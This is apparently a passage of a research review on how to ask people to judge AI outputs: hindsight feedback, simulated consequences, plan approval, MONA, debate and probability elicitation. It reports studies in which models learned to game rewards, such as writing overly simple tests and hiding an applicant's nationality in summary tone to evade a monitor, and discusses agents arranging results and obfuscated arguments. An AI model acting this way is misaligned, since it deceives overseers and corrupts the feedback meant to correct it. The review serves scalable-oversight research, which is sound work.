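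People also rated the fully trained model as more harmful than the original, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although AI judges had predicted less harm. People can expect a reply to do both more good and more harm, since a frank challenge may help one person and hurt another. The increase is small, but it shows that a question about longer-term help doesn't necessarily cover safety, so a developer would have to ask about harm separately.

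Thinking about the future may not have caused the difference between the rankings. The two questions also named different qualities, so people may have responded to "responsibility" and "comfort" more than to "longer-term" and "now". An experiment that changed only the time period would separate these explanations. The participants were also predicting how strangers would react, and nobody checked whether the advice helped anyone.

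*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this kind of shift in rankings. In one study, 49 people in jobs such as teaching and counseling ranked four replies to posts about self-discipline. They favored a human reply improved by an AI when asked which was best overall, but an AI reply improved by an AI when asked to imagine the person following the advice for several months. The paper reports no significance test for this reversal. Participants also gave the long-term ranking second, and may have thought that a new question called for a new answer. In a larger study, 161 people ranked GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 about equally overall and GPT-4o higher on the long-term question, but its long-term lead was not statistically significant.

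### Asking again after people have used the answer

Real consequences are harder to study because researchers have to find people again after they have acted. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that detected when someone had asked a chatbot about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, and requested ratings on a five-point scale. If the person later opened a related email, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about a trip, the extension showed the original conversation and requested new ratings.

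Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected both sets of ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

The replies were rated worse on every measure the second time, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not be after correcting for testing five qualities. The p-value for clarity was 0.068, even though the table shows 29 falls in clarity and no rises across 71 pairs of ratings. If those pairs were independent, chance could not plausibly explain that result, so the tests probably compared averages for each participant. That would be the right approach with eight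 people, but it would also mean that a few of them could account for most of the changes.

The ratings may have fallen for reasons other than people's experience with the advice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested, based on repeated comparisons, that people often change their ratings for no particular reason. Such random changes will mostly lower ratings if most start near the top of a five-point scale, and mostly raise harmfulness ratings if most of those start near the bottom. People may also have taken the extension's question about whether they would rate the conversation differently now as a hint that they should. A comparison group that rated the same conversations again without having acted on them would show how much of the change came from the consequences.

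The interviews give better evidence that consequences sometimes affect ratings. One participant had asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and confidently emailed the answer to colleagues. When a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed, the participant confirmed this and lowered the rating. Another followed a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to understand it, and ended up with less food than expected. But a participant who had discussed a school project with a chatbot raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several research papers.

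Two of these three people changed their minds because they had checked the answer against another source, which the person with the policy question could have done before sending the email. As in the shopping study, part of the apparent benefit of hindsight comes from checking. The recipe is different because nobody could have tasted the meal beforehand.

### When first impressions fade

Some qualities change with familiarity, even if nothing goes wrong. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 adults in the UK who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. The least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal, while the most relationship-seeking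 one was warm, talked about its supposed feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend would. The researchers assigned the versions at random, and participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100 right after it ended.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. A developer who collected feedback only in the first session would have overestimated the lasting advantage of the relationship-seeking versions almost threefold.

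The effect of time depended on what the question asked. People found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others, and this changed little over the month. For this comparison, a developer could have asked about helpfulness on the first day instead of waiting four weeks. But first-day ratings can change. Kirk and colleagues also assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and helpfulness ratings for the personal conversations fell over time.

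Each of these ratings was immediate feedback on that day's conversation. The study shows what happens when people repeat an immediate judgment after more experience, which is different from judging advice after seeing its results. Repeated ratings are a good way to detect appeal that fades, but they wouldn't reveal a false claim about a television that the user never bought.

### Blaming good decisions for bad luck

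Once evaluators know how something turned out, they may judge the result instead of the decision, which is called *outcome bias*. Suppose a chatbot recommends a surgeon with an excellent record and the operation goes badly. The patient may rate the advice as poor, although it was the best anyone could have given at the time. Evaluators may also think in retrospect that the failure was easy to foresee, which is called *hindsight bias*. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their participants' second ratings were more accurate or just reflected this bias.

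Luck mostly adds noise when the outcomes are of similar importance. Suppose plan X works 90% of the time and plan Y works 80% of the time, and evaluators prefer whichever plan worked. X succeeds while Y fails in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of comparisons, and Y succeeds while X fails in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. So when only one plan works, evaluators prefer the worse plan 31% of the time. Over many comparisons, the reward model would still learn that X is better. But more comparisons would not correct for evaluators' false expectations, which bias every judgment in the same direction.

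Rare disasters are a much more serious problem for pairwise comparisons. Suppose an agent can restructure a database with or without a backup. Skipping the backup saves an hour in 99 cases out of 100 but loses 1,000 hours of work in the other, for an average loss of about nine hours. Evaluators who see the results will still prefer the plan without a backup in 99 of 100 comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula will score that plan 4.6 points higher. Collecting more comparisons won't help, because each one records only which plan won, not by how much. Immediate feedback from an evaluator who understands the risk would be better than hindsight in this case.

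Liang and colleagues' experiments hardly test this problem. In their shopping task, the product either had the required feature or did not, and the chatbot usually had that information, so a bad purchase was good evidence of bad advice. The results of medical, financial and career advice depend far more on luck.

Developers could show evaluators many possible outcomes instead of one. For the database, the screen could show that the plan without a backup saved an hour in 99 simulations and destroyed 1,000 hours of work in one. Developers could also tell evaluators what the AI knew when it decided, and ask about the decision and the result separately. But separate questions may not be enough. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' game with random tunnels, asking which path showed better decision-making did not help people choose it.

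### Can a simulation replace waiting?

Simulated consequences arrive faster than real ones, but they may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors matter less than they seem to, because the chatbot has no incentive to lie to the customer if the world model doesn't see the conversation, since lying can't improve the simulated results. They tested the argument by replacing the large world model with the small model they were training, Llama-2-7B. The simulations became less accurate, but the trained chatbot's customers still had an average utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the large model simulated the results and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

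A bad simulation can still distort what a chatbot learns, even without an incentive to lie. If a world model wrongly predicts that products from famous brands never break, the chatbot will learn to recommend famous brands, even though the error doesn't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer.

The argument is also weaker for outputs that the simulator has to read. Developers can use a world model to check whether a television has 8K resolution without giving the model the sales conversation. But the model can't predict what will happen when an agent carries out a plan, or when someone follows advice about a divorce, without reading the plan or the advice. An AI in training could then learn to write plans that the simulator overrates, just as it could learn to write answers that people overrate. Developers might reduce this risk for software plans by running them in a test environment,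 where the software either works or fails, but they can't test advice about a divorce this way.

How far ahead to look is another difficulty. Liang and colleagues calculate how much utility an evaluator can miss by stopping after *N* steps. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the most that a comparison can be off by is

γ^(N+1) × (largest reward per step − smallest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

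Suppose each week brings a reward between 0 and 1 and counts 90% as much as the week before, so the whole future is worth at most 10 points. An evaluator who sees ten weeks ahead could be off by up to 3.1 points. Seeing 50 weeks ahead reduces the possible error to less than 0.05 points. These figures assume that the evaluator sees those weeks accurately, but simulations generally become less reliable the further ahead they go. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated situations with many stages would need a more sophisticated simulation than theirs.

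Waiting for real results avoids these errors, but it is slow and expensive, and it leaves gaps. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant $40 to $100, or roughly $4.50 to $11 for each conversation with both sets of ratings. Liang and colleagues paid $1.10 for a five-minute session with an immediate answer and a simulated result. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also got no second rating for 61% of the recorded conversations. Their method could detect only consequences that left a trace in Gmail within two weeks, and more than two-thirds of the conversations it recorded were about homework. A model trained on such data would learn mainly from tasks with quick, visible results. By the time slower results came in, the developer might have replaced the model that gave the advice.

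It can also be hard to tell what caused a real result. A participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study used a chatbot's travel plan to choose sights and hotels, but changed the schedule and checked prices elsewhere. If that trip had gone badly, the chatbot's advice might have been only a small part of the cause. Unlike real life, a simulation can repeat the same trip with only the advice changed.

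### When the AI has changed what people want

Even with a perfect record of the consequences, someone has to judge them, and that person's preferences may have changed in the meantime. In their definitions, Liang and colleagues assume that the user's preferences stay fixed while events unfold. Kirk and colleagues' study gives reason to doubt this for AI that people use every day.

After a month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking chatbots were more interested in future AI companionship than those who had talked to relationship-avoiding ones, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale after adjusting for their initial interest. In a separate experiment, in which 1,506 people had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on this interest a month later. People with relationship-seeking chatbots also felt sadder when the conversations ended, even though they were finding the chatbots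 less engaging. Across all versions, 23% of participants showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less.

Suppose a developer had collected hindsight feedback by asking these people after a month whether they wanted to keep their chatbot. The warm chatbots might have done well partly because they had made people want them. This would be harder to notice than a lie about a television, because the users would be sincere and have plenty of experience with the chatbot. Hindsight feedback would then reward an AI for changing what people want, a problem similar to the way immediate feedback can reward it for changing their expectations.

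The later judgment isn't automatically right, but a change in taste isn't always a reason to distrust it. The people who warmed to the formal chatbots may have learned what a useful assistant is like, and someone who resents frank advice today may be grateful for it next year.

Developers can collect evidence that depends less on the user's current tastes. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being before and after the month, and found that relationship-seeking AI brought no discernible benefit. These are also self-reports, but people are reporting how they feel rather than whether they like the product. A developer could also have users write down what they hope to get from the AI before they start, and later ask whether they got it. If someone wanted to feel less lonely and is just as lonely after a month, that they would miss the chatbot is not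 good evidence that it helped.

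## How should people be asked to judge long plans and work they cannot check?

Most experiments on question formats use items a person can read in a few minutes. But AI agents now finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, as the evaluation group METR reported in November 2026. Someone who must approve a day of an agent's work, such as a rewrite of a shop's payment system, often sees only a plan beforehand or a summary afterward. Reading all the code could take as long as writing it, and waiting to see whether payments fail could be expensive.

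A developer can still ask for one verdict on the whole plan. Other formats break the problem into parts or help the evaluator, but researchers have tried few of them on plans.

| Format | What it asks of the evaluator | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | Weigh the whole plan at once | Plans for answering math and trivia questions |
| A verdict on each step | Check each step and notice how the steps interact | Plans for everyday tasks, such as booking a flight |
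| Approval of where a step leads | Predict how useful the step will be | Code, loan decisions and a grid game, with automated approval instead of people |
| Smaller questions | Judge one link in an argument without seeing the rest | Claims about film reviews |
| Questions to the model | Find out what the model has left out | Short answers |
| A debate between two models | Decide which side's case survives criticism | Short answers |
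| Discussion with other evaluators | Explain a judgment and reconsider it | Short answers |

### The whole plan or each step

People can give an overall verdict on a plan quickly, but they aren't very good at telling which plans will work. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people answer math and trivia questions with the help of step-by-step plans written by language models. For each question, people picked which of two plans they expected to help them more, then had to follow one of the two, chosen at random. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one in less than 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. People also did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had picked. They tended to prefer short plans and plans that echoed the question, but neither feature predicted success.

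Some of this gap is probably noise. The researchers had only about seven attempts per plan, so chance could decide which of two similar plans counted as more helpful, and no evaluator could have predicted that. The plans were also written for people to follow, and many attempts failed because someone carried out a sound step badly. An agent that carries out its own plan may fail for other reasons.

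Asking about each step makes people look at the details, but it can hide a flaw in how the steps fit together. Suppose an agent proposes to cut an online shop's hosting bill and update its database.

| Step | Why an evaluator might approve it |
|---|---|
| 1. Move the backups to cheaper storage, which takes a day to retrieve | The shop has a second live copy of the database for emergencies |
| 2. Switch off the second live copy | The shop has backups |
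| 3. Upgrade the database software on Saturday night | Few customers are online, and the shop can quickly restore the database if the upgrade fails |

Each reason is true of the shop as it is today, but after the first two steps, a failed upgrade would close the shop for a day. An evaluator asked only "Is this step acceptable?" could approve all three steps. The form should also ask whether each step would still be acceptable after the earlier ones, or ask for a verdict on the whole plan at the end.

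Step checks have a similar weakness when AI models do the judging. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for science solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut, skipping the analysis the problem was meant to test. A model might find a number by repeatedly halving a range and make no mistake in any step. When a step-by-step error checker was used to find these solutions, only about 42% of those it flagged had taken such a shortcut.

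In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments. People could get involved in the planning, the step-by-step execution, or both. Their involvement repaired some faulty plans and fixed errors in execution, but it made the plan worse in some tasks. It also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions.

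Getting involved did not make people's trust a better guide to whether the task had gone right. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people. This matters more for approval than for editing. An evaluator who trusts the wrong plans can still make corrections that improve the work, but their approval is only as reliable as their judgment of which plans to trust.

### Approving a step for where it leads

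An agent that learns from final results may find a strategy that no evaluator would have approved, or one that distorts how those results are measured. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), propose rewarding each step for how useful an evaluator expects it to be. The training is myopic because the agent gets no credit for what happens after a step, but the evaluator considers later effects when judging it.

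Ordinary training: credit for a step = reward for the step + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: credit for a step = reward for the step + the evaluator's approval of where it leads

In one of their tasks, an AI writes tests for a program and then writes a program that has to pass them. The AI earns up to 1 point for writing correct tests and up to 1 point for passing them. Suppose its program would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and 100% of a trivial set. The total is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points with thorough tests and 1 + 1 = 2 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favors trivial tests. Under MONA, writing either set earns 1 point, and the AI gains nothing by making its later work easier. An evaluator who values thoroughness can then lead the AI to write thorough tests by giving them more approval.

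Farquhar and colleagues ran this task with a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but overly simple tests. Under MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. In another task, the model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from its own summary. The researchers set up the data so that using nationality would raise the score. Ordinary training, but not MONA, taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor didn't notice it.

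The method depends on what the developer asks the evaluator. The most cautious question is whether the step would help the evaluators finish the task themselves, but this rules out good plans that they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to ask how useful the step is likely to be, assuming the agent will continue the task. With either question, the evaluator should predict the results without seeing them. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden nationality came back. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious about hindsight feedback on long tasks, since the agent may have arranged the results that the evaluator sees.

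Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as evaluators can judge accurately. In the shop example, the three changes might be better judged as a single step, because the danger comes from combining them. The agent could also explain why a step is a good idea before the evaluator decides, although this gives it another way to win approval for a bad step.

MONA can't stop an individual step that is harmful but looks good, and it discourages excellent moves that no evaluator would understand. The MONA paper did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025. Its experiments used automated approval, so they don't show how well people can predict a step's worth. Participants in Balepur and colleagues' study could barely predict which plan would help them within the next three minutes, which suggests that people may find this difficult.

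### Splitting the question into smaller ones

If nobody has time to read the whole work, different people can each judge a small part. Ought (2020), a research organization, tested this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert who had read a review made a claim about it and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes. A second expert chose quotes that might undermine the claim. People who never saw the review then each judged one link in the argument, and the claim passed only if every link did. Some of them estimated how likely a subclaim was, given its quotes, while others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true.

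Asking about the main claim is also useful for plans, because it makes someone responsible for judging whether the parts together support that claim. In the shop example, nobody is responsible for that if each evaluator sees only one step.

People who saw only the main claims could not tell the true ones from the false ones. With the full set of links, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, but Ought chose the passing cutoffs after seeing the data. Three other settings it reports gave 55%, 59% and 67%. People also disagreed widely about the same link.

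Under one of these settings, nine false claims passed, eight of them because people overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad because of the politics. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic take on history. The opposing expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotes. A developer who splits up a plan should therefore let critics explain in their own words what is missing.

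Requiring every step to pass also becomes stricter as plans get longer. If evaluators wrongly reject a sound step 5% of the time, a sound plan with four steps passes 0.95^4 = 81% of the time. With 20 steps, it passes 36% of the time. A developer could have a second evaluator recheck each rejected step, though this would also let through more bad steps.

### Questioning one model or judging a debate

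Evaluators who can't check a piece of work can question the AI about it. This works only if they think of the right questions and get honest answers. In a debate, a second AI argues for the opposite conclusion, so it has a reason to mention whatever the first one left out. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one of two answers. They assign the answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time.

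*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Most of the debaters belonged to a university debate team and stood in for future AI systems. They could show evaluators short passages, which the screen highlighted as genuine quotes. After each round, evaluators could ask questions, state how likely each answer was, and choose whether to continue.

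*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with skeptical ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments. Its debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each, and each evaluator saw only one debate. All three studies offered two answers, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

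| Study | Who argued | Correct after hearing one adviser | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate did better in three of the four comparisons. The exception may be because GPT-4 is unconvincing when it argues for a wrong answer. People were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 did so, but only 60% of the time when a skilled person did.

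The newest study, by Carro and colleagues, reports that debate raised accuracy significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but this is weaker evidence for debate than it appears. Accuracy started below chance, so it would have risen even if everyone had ignored the debate and guessed again. The percentages imply about 92 people, too few to show clearly that 57.6% is better than guessing. The 9-point difference between debate and a single adviser could also be due to chance.

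Rahman and colleagues' figures show why a single adviser is risky even when people can ask it questions. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer against someone who had started with the right one, only 49% kept the right answer. Overall, their results imply that people were correct 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If an adviser is right a fraction *q* of the time, people's accuracy is

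q × 84% + (1 − q) × 37%

People who always follow an AI adviser's answer are right as often as the adviser is. People who judged after a debate were right 70% of the time, so following the adviser gives better results once it is right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong or has a reason to mislead. Training can provide such a reason, as it did in Liang and colleagues' shopping tasks.

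The length of a debate seems to matter. In *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, reading arguments for two competing answers did not make people more accurate. In a third of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the evaluator had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could challenge the reasoning behind the verdict. Evaluators lost a small part of their score for each extra round, which may have encouraged them to stop early. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening and after any change of mind.

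*Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalyzed earlier work in which simple methods had seemed to work. It found that people probably did well partly because they knew things the AI didn't, an advantage that will shrink as models improve. The fictional stories reduced this problem because almost nobody could have known the answers beforehand.

### Ambiguous words and arguments too long to check

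A debater can win by switching between two meanings of the same term. Suppose an agent defends a plan to delete old customer records by saying, "The database is backed up." When asked whether this is true, the agent is referring to last month's backup, which exists, but when asked whether it makes the deletion safe, the agent is referring to a backup from this morning, which doesn't exist. Each reply sounds right to an evaluator who reads it separately.

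*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how people debating physics questions could change what their earlier statements meant, and proposes *cross-examination* as a remedy. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate, what the statement meant. If the copy says "the backup" meant last month's and the debater now claims it meant this morning's, the opponent can show the evaluator the contradiction.

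They also ask evaluators which of two answers is better, rather than whether a claim is true, because a claim's truth can depend on how someone reads it. Each round includes a question about which answer is better given everything in that round, since a set of true claims can still be misleading. In the shop example, the opponent could use that question to object that three acceptable steps make a bad plan.

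Cross-examination doesn't help when neither debater knows where the mistake is. A debater might argue that a very large number has no factors because it has none below X and none above it. If another method shows that the number has factors, one of the two claims must be false. But an opponent who can't find the factors can't say which, and splitting the claims further leaves the same problem. Barnes and Christiano call arguments like this *obfuscated arguments*, and found that they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

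An obfuscated argument looks much like an honest one to the evaluator because almost all of its steps are correct. If one step in 100 is wrong and the evaluator checks ten at random, the chance of finding it is 10%. An agent's plan for a large software project could easily have 100 steps that depend on one another. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and concluded that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are short enough to search for mistakes or that would still hold despite a few mistakes.

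### Time to think and time to talk

More time could help evaluators judge a long plan, but it also means fewer judgments for the same money. Suppose a developer can pay one person to study a plan for 50 minutes or five people to study it for 10 minutes each. If each of the five is right 65% of the time and they make mistakes independently, their majority will be right 76% of the time, so the slower evaluator would have to be right more often than that to be the better choice. But their mistakes may not be independent, because a quick reading could lead all five to miss the same problem, which the slower evaluator might find.

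*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists this trade-off as an open question, along with whether people can learn how much time to spend on each choice. In theory, people should make very easy and very hard choices quickly, because extra thought changes little in either case. That rule should apply to approvals only if reviewers can answer "I can't tell". Otherwise, the hardest plans would get the least careful verdicts.

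Evaluators can also talk to one another before they decide. *Expert elicitation*, the study of how to get useful estimates from specialists, has a procedure for this called the *IDEA protocol*. For an agent's plan, it would have four stages:

1. Investigate: each person studies the plan and privately estimates, for example, the chance that it will lose data. They give a lowest and highest plausible figure as well as a best guess.
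2. Discuss: everyone sees the group's estimates and compares reasons, with a facilitator to keep the conversation open.
3. Estimate: each person privately gives a new estimate.
4. Aggregate: the organizer combines the new estimates, usually by averaging them.

Having people make their first estimates privately keeps the most confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point. Discussion can then reveal that people read the question differently, and they don't have to agree at the end. In tests on forecasting and ecological questions, second estimates have tended to be more accurate than first ones. Those questions had numerical answers that the organizers could later check, but an agent's plan often doesn't.

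Carro and colleagues used a similar order for short answers. After reading a debate and answering alone, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator and then answered again. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Everyone in a group had read the same short debate and so had little new information to share, which means the result doesn't show that discussion is useless. People who had each studied a different part of a long plan would have more to tell one another.

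The researchers also reported that majority voting produced larger gains than discussion. But they calculated the votes from answers people had already given in other parts of the study. Individuals in that pool were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, and the majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, so nearly all the improvement was already present in the individual answers.

Forcing a group to agree may make its judgments less accurate. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of an AI model to reach a consensus, the copies' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority gave up their answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% when they were free to disagree. The researchers had instructed the copies to hold particular beliefs, so people may behave differently. Still, the result supports ending with private estimates, as the IDEA protocol does.

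### Would a small change reverse the verdict?

A question format isn't much use for approving plans if a trivial edit can change the answer from yes to no. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this problem, and calls for experiments on how small changes in the input affect the results of such methods.

In the structured debates that Barnes and Christiano describe, each round picks out one disputed claim, and the evaluator decides the debate by judging the last and narrowest one. Rewording an early argument could therefore change which claim the evaluator judges. The research project *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* is running experiments on how such details affect verdicts.

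The agenda lists several other open questions about the formats in this area:

- Does discussing an output before rating it lead to better-trained models? Carro and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't train a model on the verdicts.
- Which questions to a model best reveal whether its answer is right, and do people ask them?
- Does cross-examination help in new experiments with people? Michael and colleagues did not use it.
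- Does a newer kind of debate, designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, work with human participants? So far it has only theoretical support.

As a small first test of whether judgments of plans are stable, a developer could show one group the shop's three steps on a single screen, another group the same steps on three screens, and a third group the steps with the first two swapped. None of these changes affects the danger to the shop, so any difference in approval rates beyond chance would come from the format.

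## How can evaluators be asked to report their true beliefs and doubts?

An evaluator who approves the shop's database upgrade may be 95% sure it is safe or only 55% sure, but the developer sees the same click. A "can't judge" button identifies only the people who have no idea. To learn about partial doubts, the developer has to ask evaluators how sure they are, and may have to pay them in a way that rewards honest answers.

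### Words, numbers and ranges

People attach different numbers to words like "likely", so two evaluators who choose that word might mean 60% and 85%. Printing numbers beside the words helps. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used "unlikely" for 10–40% and "even chance" for 40–60%. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 328 people practiced on five examples with feedback, then rated how likely one statement made another, using a slider from 0 to 100 with a guide to its values. A guide makes answers easier to compare, though it could pull those answers toward the values it mentions.

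Some people use numbers inconsistently. In an experiment in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, evaluators gave the probability that they would prefer one AI-made image to another and the probability of the reverse. The two should add up to 100%. The researchers excluded anyone whose answers for any pair totaled more than 110%, and after this and other checks, only 29 of 60 people remained. Their preferences were clearer than the whole group's, but filtering this strictly leaves only people who are comfortable with probabilities.

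When estimating a quantity, such as how many hours the upgrade will close the shop, people can give a range instead of a single guess, but their ranges are usually too narrow. Ranges that people are 90% sure about typically contain the right answer only about half the time, according to Haran, whose dissertation tests ways to reduce the problem.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let people choose their own level of confidence. For the shop, their four-step question would go like this:

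1. Realistically, what is the shortest time the shop could be closed?
2. What is the longest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true time will fall between your shortest and longest?

(Collins and Mandel use similar wording but ask about confidence before the best guess.) An analyst can then stretch each range to a common confidence level. If an evaluator gives a low estimate of 1 hour, a high estimate of 9 hours, a best guess of 3 hours and 60% confidence in the range, the analyst can get an 80% range by multiplying each estimate's distance from the best guess by 80/60, or about 1.33. The new range runs from 20 minutes to 11 hours.

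In three studies, 21, 24 and 34 experts estimated disease rates or the numbers of marine invertebrates. Their 80% ranges contained the right answer 68.1% of the time, so they were still overconfident, but much less so than in earlier research. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues also compared the four-step format with a three-step version that assigned the confidence level in advance. The four-step format reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing.

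Haran's method divides all possible values into intervals and asks for the probability of each. An evaluator might put 80% on no closure, 12% on less than an hour, 7% on 1 to 24 hours and 1% on more than a day. The method reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computerized tool that asks people for a series of relative judgments instead of direct estimates, then works out which values are consistent with their choices. In four experiments, the tool produced less overconfident ranges and more accurate best guesses than eight formats that asked for the values directly.

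None of these experiments involved AI outputs. Haran's format looks the most useful for approving plans because an 80% range can leave out a rare disaster. If skipping a backup saves an hour in 99 cases out of 100 and causes a disaster in the other, a well-calibrated evaluator could give an 80% range that includes only the saved hour.

### Asking for a date or a probability

Question format affects even people with technical training. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, many of whom forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of respondents saw *fixed years* and gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. The others saw *fixed probabilities* and gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

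Both versions ask for points on the same curve, so someone who thinks the chance will reach 50% in 17 years should give at least 50% for 20 years. But the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years in the fixed-years group. That 17-year gap is wider than the 13 years by which the overall forecast had moved since the 2022 survey, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave them equal weight and arrived at 2047.

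The listed years may act as anchors. A researcher who sees "50 years" may take it as a hint that such a long wait is plausible. The years can vary even within one survey. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the last date was 50 years away for one group of respondents and 40 for another.

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task. This gap is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do any job made up of tasks. But the questions also differed in other ways. Only respondents to the task question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers,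 which may have made people think of difficulties they would otherwise have overlooked. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

Answers about human extinction were inconsistent too. On average, respondents gave a 16.2% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Other respondents gave a 19.4% chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The questions received 1,321 and 661 answers respectively, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, and answers differed in the same direction in 2022. The second estimate may have been higher because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

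Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on the question format. Estimates were much lower when people saw example odds for other rare events. If an approval form asks for whole percentages, the smallest nonzero risk an evaluator can report is 1 in 100. If the risks that matter are closer to 1 in 10,000, the form should offer odds that small, along with familiar examples.

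The survey's dates are no longer current. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecaster in 2025 expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. Those forecasters were a different group answering a narrower question, so the change in dates isn't due only to new evidence.

Researchers can also misreport what they asked. The comments on *Introducing LEAP*, about a panel of AI experts, describe a dispute over one such case. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%, which the organizers first presented as the probability of that scenario, then corrected after critics objected. The two can differ, because someone who is certain that AI will end up halfway between two scenarios might still predict that the panel will split evenly.

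### Paying for honest probabilities

Evaluators may exaggerate their confidence to look competent, or give a number without much thought. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of calculating pay so that people earn the most on average by reporting exactly what they believe. A common one uses the *Brier loss*, which is the squared difference between the reported probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

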